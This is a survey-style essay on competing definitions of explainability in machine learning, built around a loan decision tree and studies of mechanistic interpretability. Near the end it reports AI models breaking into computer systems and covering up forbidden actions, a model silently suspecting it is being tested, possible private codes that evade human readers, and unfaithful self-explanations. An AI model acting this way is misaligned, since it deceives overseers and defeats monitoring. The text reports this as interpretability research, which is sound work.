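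The equation also appears in Sokol and Vogt (2023), *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, with "Context" in place of "Background Knowledge". Context covers both what the explainee knows and the situation in which people use the model. This seems an improvement, because the same applicant may need different explanations at different times. Before choosing a lender, she would want to know all four rules, but after a refusal she would mainly want to know what to change.

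Sokol and Vogt also distinguish procedural reasoning, in which the explainee uses only the information provided, from creative reasoning, which takes outside knowledge and some ingenuity. Tracing an application through the tree is procedural. It takes creative reasoning to work out that the lender probably cares about years in the job because a steady income makes repayment more likely, as that reason isn't in any of the rules.

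Some transparent models give a person almost nothing to reason about. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a linear model with only a few weights, trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model computes from the original data. A loan applicant might learn that the lender's model doubled component 40 of her embedding and subtracted component 17. She could check the arithmetic, but she couldn't work out from it what to do about the result.

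### When an algorithm does part of the reasoning

The loan tree with two million nodes is just as transparent as the small one, but a drawing of it wouldn't explain anything to most people. Sokol and Flach suggest handing part of the reasoning to an algorithm, which can look for two neighbouring outcomes that hang from the same question and differ in their result. On the small tree, this would go as follows:

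1. Find the outcome the applicant reached, which is the refusal under rule 4.
2. Go back to the question just before it, which is whether she has at least 5 years in the job.
3. Look at the other outcome of that question, which is approval.
4. Tell her the difference: another two years in the job would have got her the loan.

A computer could do the same in the large tree almost instantly and give the applicant a sentence she can read. If both neighbouring outcomes were refusals, it would have to search further up the tree. These steps can also miss an easier option. Even in the small tree, they don't show that another 2,000 of income would have been enough, because the income question is one level higher.

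Explanations of this kind come directly from the model, so they are true of it as long as the algorithm works properly. Sokol and Vogt contrast them with explanations from a separate model that imitates the original. They also point out that the usual distinction between readable models and post-hoc explanation is less clear here, since a program produces the explanation after training in both cases.

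The applicant still understands only her own refusal. Sokol and Vogt acknowledge that such an explanation is partial and doesn't apply to other cases. Whether the large tree is now explainable to her depends on whether she was supposed to understand her refusal or the tree, and the equation doesn't specify which.

### Properties, roles and actions

Sokol and Flach use their definition to sort the field's vocabulary into three groups. Transparency, interpretability and intelligibility are properties of a system. Justification, evidence and reason are roles that information about the system can play. Interpreting, comprehending and making sense of something are actions, which may lead to understanding under the right circumstances.

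They list simulatability among the properties, but soon afterwards they describe it as an action that doesn't necessarily bring understanding. The two descriptions are compatible if one separates the model from the person. Being short enough to work through is a property of the loan tree, and working through it is an action the person takes. A researcher can estimate the property from the size of the tree, but has to observe the person to find out what she learned from working through it.

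Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead define interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever a model does to clarify how it works. Sokol and Flach also treat explainability as a process, but one that is complete only when the person receiving the explanation understands.

### A tree that people could see but misread

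Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found a gap between transparency and understanding in an experiment reported in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. One set of models predicted which students would fail, and the other predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a tree or a linear formula, and one black box, which combined many trees. Some of the black boxes came with a chart of how each feature affected the prediction. Everyone also saw which features mattered most to the model overall. Participants then had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the model's most important feature.

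People did worst at naming the feature when they had the tree. Bell and colleagues report that they tended to pick the question at the top or one of those at the bottom, although they had been given the correct information. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground, 20 the house's grade and 2 the view, so at least 46 were wrong whichever answer was correct. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula for houses, 71 chose the grade. Answers varied less for the education tree, where 65 of 83 people chose the student's first-year grade.

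The top question in the loan tree needn't be the most important. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 50 have a debt ratio above 40%, and 600 of the others earn at least 30,000. The debt question then settles 50 cases, the income question settles 600, and the question about years in the job settles the remaining 350. With a different set of applicants, debt might settle the most cases. A reader can't tell from the four rules alone which question matters most in practice, because that also depends on who applies.

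The experiment probably exaggerates the confusion, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge. Participants saw the details of one student or house but had to name the feature that mattered most to the model as a whole, and some answered for the individual case instead. For an individual case, a question near the bottom of the tree can be a sensible answer, since the loan applicant's refusal depended on the last two questions in the loan tree.

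Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, and people rated the interpretable models as more confusing. They suggest that users can understand what a system does without knowing how it works, as people do with a television. But one prediction and one question about features are a weak test of understanding, because a person who passed both might still know very little about the model. The stronger result is that showing people a small tree didn't ensure that they read it correctly.

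### Testing for understanding

An obvious objection to Sokol and Flach's definition is that it defines "explainable" in terms of "understanding", which is hardly clearer. Sokol and Flach accept that one must specify what it means to attain understanding before judging an explanation. They answer that questioning can test understanding, and suggest that a program could ask the questions at whatever level of detail is required.

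For the loan tree, the test might include these questions:

- Would the applicant have got the loan with an income of 31,000?
- Why wouldn't paying off debt have helped her?
- Would the lender approve someone with an income of 90,000 and a debt ratio of 41%?
- If the lender refuses someone with a high income, which entry should a clerk check first?

An applicant who knows only the reasons for her own refusal could answer the first two questions and might well fail the others. Whether the tree is explainable to her then depends on the questions and the pass mark. Questions only about outputs test simulatability in the predictive sense, while questions about how the rules lead to a decision test something closer to a structural mental model. The reply makes the definition testable, but choosing the questions revives most of the disagreement the definition was meant to settle.

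There is good reason to ask different people different questions. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's view that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are the parts one can cite to explain what the system does, and Zednik argues that which parts are appropriate depends on the person. A fair test for a bank teller who enters applications would therefore be useless for an engineer who maintains the program.

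Some researchers doubt that understanding can serve as a measure of explainability, even with the right questions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say it is hard to judge objectively whether a person has understood something, but that one could objectively measure how far a model's internals can be explained. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, but calls this a working definition rather than a measurement scale. He treats the recipient's understanding as something to establish by observation, which is consistent with Sokol and Flach's proposal.

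Just asking people whether they understand would be easier but less reliable, because people are subject to the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understand more than they do. Sokol and Flach note that having to explain something helps people notice how little they know. GPT-4's explanations hardly improved students' predictions of its answers, but a researcher who had relied on the students' confidence would have concluded that the explanations worked very well.

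### Understanding the cause of a decision

Biran and Cotton proposed, and Miller adopted, a narrower definition of explainability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a ...". Sokol and Flach welcome its focus on the person receiving the explanation. The observer has to understand one decision rather than a whole model, so someone testing that understanding has a better idea of what to ask. Predicting the decision correctly isn't enough, since a person can do that and still be wrong about its cause, as with Rudin's imagined rearrest model.

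Sokol and Flach object to the word "cause", which they would reserve for insights from causal models. The objection matters if "cause" refers to causes in the world, because nobody can tell from the loan tree whether a short time in the job causes people to default. But the definition is about the cause of a *decision*, and the tree is enough to establish that. If the applicant's income is changed to 31,000 and the tree is run again, the refusal becomes an approval.

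The harder problem is that a decision rarely has just one cause. The applicant's income was too low and her time in the job was too short, and fixing either would have been enough to change the decision. If she names only her income, she has understood the cause to some degree, but the definition doesn't specify the degree. Researchers who use the definition have to choose a measure of understanding, and Bell and colleagues, who adapted their definition from Miller's, chose the two tasks described above. Neither task directly tests whether a person knows what caused a particular decision.

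### Lipton's categories and Marr's levels

People can also understand the same system at different levels. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels, and Sokol and Flach suggest that Lipton's three forms of transparency are roughly a modern version of them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes Marr's levels in terms that fit a trained model. The table applies the levels to the loan tree and shows which form of transparency Sokol and Flach pair with each.

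| Marr's level | In the loan tree | Paired with |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory: the goal of the system, as a mapping from inputs to outputs | Approve people who are likely to repay | Decomposability |
| Representation and algorithm: how the system represents inputs and outputs, and the steps between them | Compare three numbers with cutoffs, in order | Algorithmic transparency |
| Implementation: the physical or software form of those steps | The lender's computer, or a clerk with an index card | Simulatability |

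The pairings don't fit well. Decomposability requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning, while computational theory is about what the whole system is for. The small loan network has the same goal as the tree, but knowing that goal doesn't help explain what unit B stands for. Simulatability is also a poor match for implementation. A person who works through the tree on paper needs to know its algorithm, which is the second level, but not how the lender's computer runs it, which is the third.

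The middle pairing fails because Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns "the learning algorithm itself", meaning how training arrives at a model, while Marr's second level, applied to a trained model, concerns the steps from an application to a decision. If Marr's levels are applied to training instead, as Davies and Khakzar say some earlier researchers did, the training procedure becomes the algorithm and the middle pairing works. But the other two pairings then fit less well, because decomposability and simulatability are about the finished model.

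Some authors have changed the meaning of Lipton's term "algorithmic transparency" in a way that would make the middle pairing defensible. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), like Billa and colleagues, applies it to the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Sokol and Flach can't easily appeal to this usage, because elsewhere in their paper they link algorithmic transparency to the training algorithm.

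Their definition of explainability doesn't depend on the comparison, and Marr's levels are useful without it. Marr argued that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, because the structure of feathers makes sense only in light of aerodynamics. Davies and Khakzar make a related point about neural networks. Without further interpretation, one can say only that the network's internal numbers are its representations and its calculation is its algorithm, which is true of every network and so doesn't explain any particular one. Someone who has all 13 parameters of the loan network can say no more than this until someone works out what the hidden units represent.

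### Constraints chosen for the domain

Rudin instead defines an interpretable model by its form, which usually obeys constraints that make the model useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. One such constraint is monotonicity, which means that the output can move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never count against an applicant. Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition, because the right constraints differ between domains. Limiting a model to a few inputs may suit lending, but limiting a photograph classifier to a few pixels would not make it easier to understand.

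Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn this into a formula for training. Among the models f under consideration, choose the one with the smallest value of

average loss on the data + C × interpretability penalty(f), subject to interpretability constraint(f)

The loss measures the model's errors, and C sets how much accuracy one gives up for a lower penalty. Suppose the loss is the share of past loans that a tree gets wrong, and the penalty is its number of outcomes. A tree with 4 outcomes gets 12% wrong, and a tree with 40 outcomes gets 10% wrong. If C is 0.001, the small tree scores 0.12 + 0.004 = 0.124 and the large one 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14, so the formula selects the small tree. If C is 0.0001, the scores are 0.1204 and 0.104, and it selects the large one. A constraint, by contrast, allows no trade-off, so a tree that ever penalised a higher income would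 be excluded however accurate it was.

A developer can check many constraints without asking anyone what they understand. In the 13-parameter loan network, income affects the output through three hidden units. Multiplying the weights along each route gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, −0.2 × −1 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. None is negative, so a higher income can never hurt an applicant. The same check for the debt ratio gives −0.6, −0.3 and −0.4, so a higher debt ratio can never help. These six multiplications cover every possible applicant, which test cases could not do with so little computation.

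Rudin's strongest example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If the people who enter them make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. With two entries, about 2% of forms would contain a mistake, and a defendant could check both entries herself.

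Constraints can also protect people against rules that are clear but wrong. Doctors who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could have required that the model never lower a patient's predicted risk because of asthma. But constraints only prevent mistakes that someone anticipated, so the doctors would have had to think of asthma first.

Sokol and Vogt criticise definitions of this kind for neglecting people without technical or domain expertise. A model can satisfy every constraint that the lender's engineers and experts chose and still make no sense to an applicant. Rudin and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a model that solves their formula wouldn't necessarily be interpretable enough to use, and that developers may have to revise their definition of interpretability several times with domain experts. Developers then judge the penalty by the experts' reactions. In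 practice, this is fairly close to testing what people understand, although the people are experts.

### Four symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) want a definition of interpretability that researchers can test formally. They define a symmetry as a transformation that preserves some structure, and they call a model interpretable to a user if it satisfies four symmetries.

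Inference equivariance means that the user can predict the model's outputs. More exactly, it holds if two ways of reaching a decision on an application give the same result for every input. One is to run the model and translate its output into the user's own words, say from 0 to "refuse". The other is to translate the inputs into the user's terms and then apply her mental model. Barbiero and colleagues regard this condition as essential but not sufficient, partly because there are usually far too many inputs to check.

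Information invariance requires that a much simpler summary can replace the model's input without losing anything relevant to the output. This reduces the number of cases to check. With whole-number records, the loan tree had 1,035,351 possible applicants, but its output depends only on whether the debt ratio exceeds 40%, whether income is at least 30,000 and whether the applicant has at least 5 years in the job. These three conditions have eight combinations. If a person can tell which side of a cutoff a number falls on, eight questions are enough to check that she can predict the tree's output for every applicant.

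Concept-closure invariance means a translation must keep the meaning of terms. For example, a translation can replace "black" with "noir" because both words apply to the same objects. Replacing "has a high debt ratio" with "owes a lot of money" would change the meaning, since a rich applicant may owe a lot and still have a low ratio.

Structural invariance means that the model must be of a kind the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that tends to output yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't represent it. He would start with a constant b, add w₁ if the first condition holds and w₂ if the second does, and answer yes when the total is above zero. He needs b < 0 to be right when neither condition holds, and both w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 to be right when only one does. Adding the last two inequalities and subtracting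 b gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since −b is positive, he will wrongly answer yes when both conditions hold. A researcher who can also think in sums that change slope at some point can represent the model, so it is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

This is the most precise of the definitions, and three of its four symmetries refer to the user, so a formal definition can still take people into account. But Barbiero and colleagues take the set of mental models available to each user as given. Applying the definition to a real applicant would require finding out what kinds of model she can reason about, through the same sort of questioning that Sokol and Flach recommend.

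The definition also requires only that a suitable mental model *exist* within the user's range, so she need not have formed it. If she can reason about linear models of any size, the linear model with 100,000 named inputs meets the structural condition for her, although she will never learn its weights. Limiting the size of her mental models would exclude such cases, but the result would then depend on where one sets the limit, as it did with Lipton's "reasonable time".

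### Form without data or domain knowledge

In their definitions for physicists, Gambhir and colleagues separate a model's form from its subject more sharply than Rudin does. They describe interpretability as "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its real value or is 1, because the formula is the same. They allow some exceptions, such as when a parameter is zero and part of the formula disappears. By the same reasoning, the loan tree would be just as interpretable if its first cutoff were 4% instead of 40%, even though it would then turn away almost anyone with debts.

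They compare interpretability to the length of a model's description, which suggests a way to measure it. No general procedure can find a model's shortest description, but one can still compare the four rules with 42,000 printed pages. The strongest argument for leaving out the subject matter comes from their discussion of replication. Scientists need to be able to follow and repeat each other's procedures whether or not the procedures are correct, and they can't find a mistake in a procedure they can't follow.

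For Gambhir and colleagues, explainability, unlike interpretability, involves linking a model to existing knowledge. They argue that explainability requires at least some interpretability, because one has to identify a part or behaviour of a model before relating it to what is already known. But a model can be interpretable without being explainable, since a researcher may see which patterns an image network responds to without knowing what they correspond to in physics.

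Their definition of interpretability also depends partly on people. They describe interpretability as a statement about "a user's ability to compute, approximate, or describe the model", and users differ in ability. A physicist may see at a glance how a formula behaves, while a student has to work it out. The formula is the same length for both, so length can't measure that difference.

### Counting parts and questioning people

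A large practical advantage of measures of form is that a computer can apply them during training. It may use the formula from Rudin and colleagues to compare thousands of candidate models, and nobody could question applicants about each one. The results are also repeatable. Two developers who count the outcomes of the same tree will get the same number, and that number doesn't depend on who reads the tree.

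Neither the count nor the constraints can show that people have misread the model. The housing tree in Bell and colleagues' study was small enough to display on a screen, yet most people named the wrong feature, and only questioning them exposed the error. But scores from questioning apply only to the people and questions tested, so a lender can't assume that applicants will understand a tree that property workers understood.

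A measure of a model's form can substitute for a measure of understanding if researchers first check it against people's answers, as Virgolin and colleagues did by fitting their score for formulas to survey responses. Their score left about half of the variation in the responses unexplained, so it would be a reasonable way to choose between candidate formulas but a poor way to judge whether a particular person understood one.

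## Where the definitions disagree on the same cases

Definitions of explainability can conflict on the same case. The table applies five of them to seven cases. Each case specifies a system and a person with certain information about it, because applying any of the five definitions requires both.

| Case | Step-through simulatability | Predictive simulatability | Functional mental model | Structural mental model | Understanding |
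|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan tree, for an applicant who has the four rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tree of depth 20, for an applicant who has a printout | One path, not the whole | Yes | Yes | No | Her refusal only |
| A linear model with two weights on meaningless features, for an applicant who has the formula | Yes | Only from the features | Only to apply | How, not why | No |
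| A music recommender, for a listener who steers it well | No | Roughly | Yes | No | Depends on the questions |
| A language model, for someone who reads its explanations | No | Fairly well | Yes | No | Only if they are true |
| A loan officer, for an applicant who hears the officer's reasons | No | Perhaps | Yes | Of the reasons, not the brain | Usually |
| A partly reverse-engineered language model, for the researchers | No | On some prompts | Yes | In part | In part |

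The loan tree is explainable under all five definitions. If every model were this small and had such familiar inputs, researchers could use one word for all five without noticing that they differ.

The functional column barely distinguishes the cases, because people can learn to use a system without an explanation. Kulesza and colleagues introduced functional models to describe what users know, not to define explainability, and a functional model would define it poorly.

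### Trees and linear models

Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability give different results for the tree of depth 20, since the applicant can trace any single decision but can't contemplate the whole tree. Lipton doesn't choose between them, though his phrase about the entire model favours the stricter one. The applicant can use the printout to predict the outcome for anyone who applies, but she has no structural model of the tree because she has followed only a few of its 1,048,576 paths.

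Sokol and Vogt argue that parts of a large tree can remain interpretable. Someone interested in one group of applicants can ignore most of the tree, and sometimes a single rule accounts for the behaviour they want to understand. If nearly all of the 524,288 outcomes on one side of the first question were refusals, one sentence would describe that half of the tree fairly well. A tree's interpretability therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on its size.

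The linear model doubles component 40 of the applicant's embedding and subtracts component 17. Suppose it approves anyone who scores zero or more. If the components are 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and the model refuses the loan. The applicant can do this sum in seconds, so she will predict every output correctly if a tester gives her the components. If the tester instead gives her an income of 28,000 and a debt ratio of 35%, she can only guess, because another model turned those figures into the embedding.

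Step-through simulatability has the same ambiguity. Lipton has the person start from "the input data". If that means the application form, the person would also have to work through the embedding model.

The applicant knows how the formula combines the two components but does not know why a lender should care about either. She also knows how to submit an application but not how to improve one, so even her functional model is partial.

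### A listener, a language model and a loan officer

A listener who steers AuPair well knows which actions get her the music she wants. Whether she can predict what the program will do depends on how exact the prediction has to be. She may know that banning the 1980s will get rid of the synthesisers, but she couldn't say which of 36,000 songs would play next. Sokol and Flach think this knowledge falls short of understanding, but she would pass their test if it covered only what she wanted to know.

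Someone who reads a language model's explanations can predict its behavior fairly well, but the explanations may be false. Mayne and colleagues looked at what had changed between two questions when an explanation misled all five predictors. In the task of predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, changing the person's education made such a failure about 1.4 times as likely, and changing their occupation made it about 1.25 times as likely. Changing their sex, race or age made no difference. They attribute most of the failures to the difficulty of describing how a model uses the features most relevant to the task, rather than to an attempt to hide social bias.

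An explanation can even support correct predictions while being false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the language model Claude added 36 and 59. One group of computations estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. A reader who believes this will correctly predict Claude's answer to every sum it gets right, because both methods give the same result.

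Even a mistake might not reveal that the explanation is false. If Claude's rough estimate put the sum in the eighties instead of the nineties, it would answer 85, the same answer a person gets by forgetting to carry. The reader would pass most prediction tests with the wrong model of how Claude adds.

A loan officer's reasons raise the same doubt, since they don't describe the officer's brain. Lipton observes that people still treat human decisions as interpretable. He sees a contradiction between two popular notions of interpretability, one that requires transparency and one that accepts a post-hoc explanation. He also thinks reasons can be useful without revealing inner workings. In his example, a doctoral student asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser names a conference without giving reasons, she can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own.

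One could test whether the officer's reasons help anyone predict the officer's next decision by giving the officer pairs of similar applications, as Mayne and colleagues did with language models. Anyone who demands this test of a language model but not of the officer should be able to justify the difference.

### A partly reverse-engineered network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network by finding the mechanisms inside it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take their account of a mechanism from the philosophy of science. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what they do, and how they work together to produce some behaviour. Someone who knows the mechanism should also be able to say how to change the behaviour. An accurate list of which inputs lead to which outputs isn't enough.

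*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the work into three steps:

1. Break the network into components.
2. Describe what each component does, including what activates it and what effects it has on later components.
3. Test the descriptions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. The model's neurons made poor components because each one typically responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers labelled features by reading text that activated them. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others, removed those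 that contributed little, and grouped features with related meanings.

In one case, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the original model's internal activity. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

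This is structural knowledge, at least of one answer. A person who had seen only Claude's outputs could have predicted "Austin" but would have had no reason to expect "Sacramento" after the swap. People who knew the connections in Kieras and Bovair's control panel had a similar advantage, because they could work out the effect of an action nobody had taught them.

Knowing a mechanism can also help people predict how a model will respond to ordinary questions. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. When the researchers activated such features artificially, Claude answered that Michael Batkin, whose name was unfamiliar to it, plays chess. This suggests that Claude is especially likely to make up answers about people whose names are familiar to it but about whom it has no other information, and the researchers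 found that this can happen.

However, nobody can step through the result. Just looking at all 30 million features would take almost a year at one a second. A person could follow the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt by hand, but it applies only to that prompt and leaves out much of the calculation. The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. It also needs error terms to correct for its differences from the original, and nobody can interpret these.

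Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. The structural knowledge is therefore partial and held by specialists. Williams and colleagues say mechanistic interpretability aims to produce explanations for theorists rather than the general public.

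Researchers also disagree about what the parts are. The methods for finding features may produce one broad feature or several narrower ones depending on their settings, with no principled way to choose. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, two researchers could have different structural models of the same network and both be right. Biologists similarly study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as more real than the others.

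### What the evidence for a mechanism supports

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Several methods of explaining neural networks, including some that intervene on the network, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

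*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of causal claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out which claims different kinds of evidence support. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: certain internal activity tends to occur when the model refuses | People can detect refusals from this activity | The model uses this activity to refuse |
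| Intervention: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | A claim about that prompt | Claims about other prompts |

A researcher who has found only an association is in much the same position as the broker who predicts a bank's rejections.

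An intervention provides better evidence, but researchers can still read too much into it. The small loan network gave the applicant a score of −0.5. Setting unit B to zero raises the score to 3.4, so the network approves the loan. This doesn't establish that unit B is the mechanism of refusal, because raising unit A from 2 to 2.4 also gets the loan approved, with a score of 0.1, and so does raising unit C from 0 to 0.3.

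Joshi and colleagues make the same point about language models. Even if changing one component is enough to alter the output, that component may not be necessary, and other components might have the same effect. The Sacramento result shows that swapping the state features is enough to redirect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed features, which is a step toward testing necessity. But according to Joshi and colleagues, claiming that a component was necessary on a particular prompt also requires specifying what else stays fixed.

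Joshi and colleagues assessed 185 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. For example, researchers might write that a model "encodes" a concept when they have shown only that they can detect the concept in its activity. "Encodes" suggests structural knowledge, but detection alone supports only prediction.

The percentage is rough. A language model made the initial classifications under human oversight, and seven models that repeated the classifications agreed only moderately. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are allowed. Joshi and colleagues warn that it measures how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

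### From complete explanation to readable text

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that the team had mainly aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking networks into components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on research likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

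Lindsey says this work has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents often want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

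Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to turn internal activity into text:

1. One copy of the model turns a piece of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description.
2. A second copy turns the description back into numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the new numbers are close to the original ones.

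This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. This matters because the two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a phrase means something different to the second copy than to a human reader.

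Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of another tool of this kind, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The new version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

The older goal, finding a network's parts and their causal roles, serves the structural definition of explainability. The newer one mainly serves understanding by a given audience, because reading a sentence takes much less training than reading a graph of features. It also helps with prediction, since someone who reads that the model suspects it is being tested has reason to expect unusual behaviour. But the description doesn't identify the parts that produced the suspicion or what they will affect next, so it provides little structural knowledge. It is also a post-hoc explanation and may be unfaithful.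 Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on practical problems and measuring its progress on them. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task guarantees success elsewhere only if the test rules out other accounts of the model that would have worked equally well on the task but would fail in use.

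Some researchers have become more hopeful about explaining whole networks. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons in earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design problems and weak tools. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of a well-known image network, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

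If Cammarata is right, researchers may not need replacement models, and complete structural knowledge is a more realistic goal. But giving every neuron a clear meaning would make a network decomposable, not simulatable, because a person doing one operation a second would still need more than 60,000 years to compute one token from a trillion-parameter network, assuming it used all its parameters.

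### Which definitions imply which

The next table shows whether a person who meets the definition in each row must also meet the others. Each "no" comes with a counterexample.

| A person who can… | Step through it | Predict it | Use it | Say how and why it works | Understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step through it | – | Yes, with enough time and the model's own inputs | No: someone who has the loan rules but doesn't know how to apply | No: the clerk with the 13-parameter network | No: the linear model on embeddings |
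| Predict it | No: the broker | – | No: an outsider who has a table of the lender's decisions | No: the broker | No: the reader who thinks Claude carried the 1 |
| Use it | No: the AuPair listener | No: the AuPair listener, if she must name the next song | – | No: the AuPair listener | No: the AuPair listener, if the questions are about its method |
| Say how and why it works | No: k-nearest neighbours with a million applicants | No: k-nearest neighbours, without a computer | No: an engineer who has never seen the application form | – | Yes, if the questions are about the model |
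| Understand it | No: k-nearest neighbours again | No: k-nearest neighbours again | No: an auditor who knows the rules but not the software | Yes, if she must understand the whole model | – |

A person who can work through a model can also predict its output, but the study of apartment prices showed that she will not necessarily do so.

A structural model and an understanding of the whole system are nearly the same. Sokol and Flach's definition differs mainly because what the explainee has to understand depends on her needs. An applicant who only has to understand why she was refused doesn't need a structural model of the whole decision tree, while one who wants to know whether job stability really predicts repayment needs more than a structural model, because the answer isn't in the tree.

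When a model is small, meeting one definition of explainability more often means meeting others. Anyone who can say how and why the loan tree works can also step through it and so predict its output. But a person who knows how a model works can't run it by hand if it has a million stored applicants or billions of parameters, so a model that large can meet some definitions and fail others.

Researchers may disagree about a case because they disagree about whether being able to carry out a model's calculation is enough to make it explainable. The clerk who ran the 13-parameter network passes Slack and colleagues' test but wouldn't satisfy Sokol and Flach. Researchers may also disagree about whether being able to predict a model's output correctly is enough. If it is, the false story that Claude adds by carrying the 1 makes its addition explainable, because someone who believes the story can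 still predict Claude's answers.

Someone who rejects both may still not require knowledge of the mechanism. People who accept a loan officer's reasons don't ask for a description of the officer's brain. If they require a mechanism for software, the reverse-engineered network only partly meets that requirement, and descriptions of its internal activity barely meet it, however useful they are to a monitor.

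The same model can also count as explainable to one audience but not to another. A program can simulate the whole tree of depth 20, but the applicant can't. A researcher who has spent hours on the graph for the Dallas prompt can learn something from it, but it would mean little to most Claude users.
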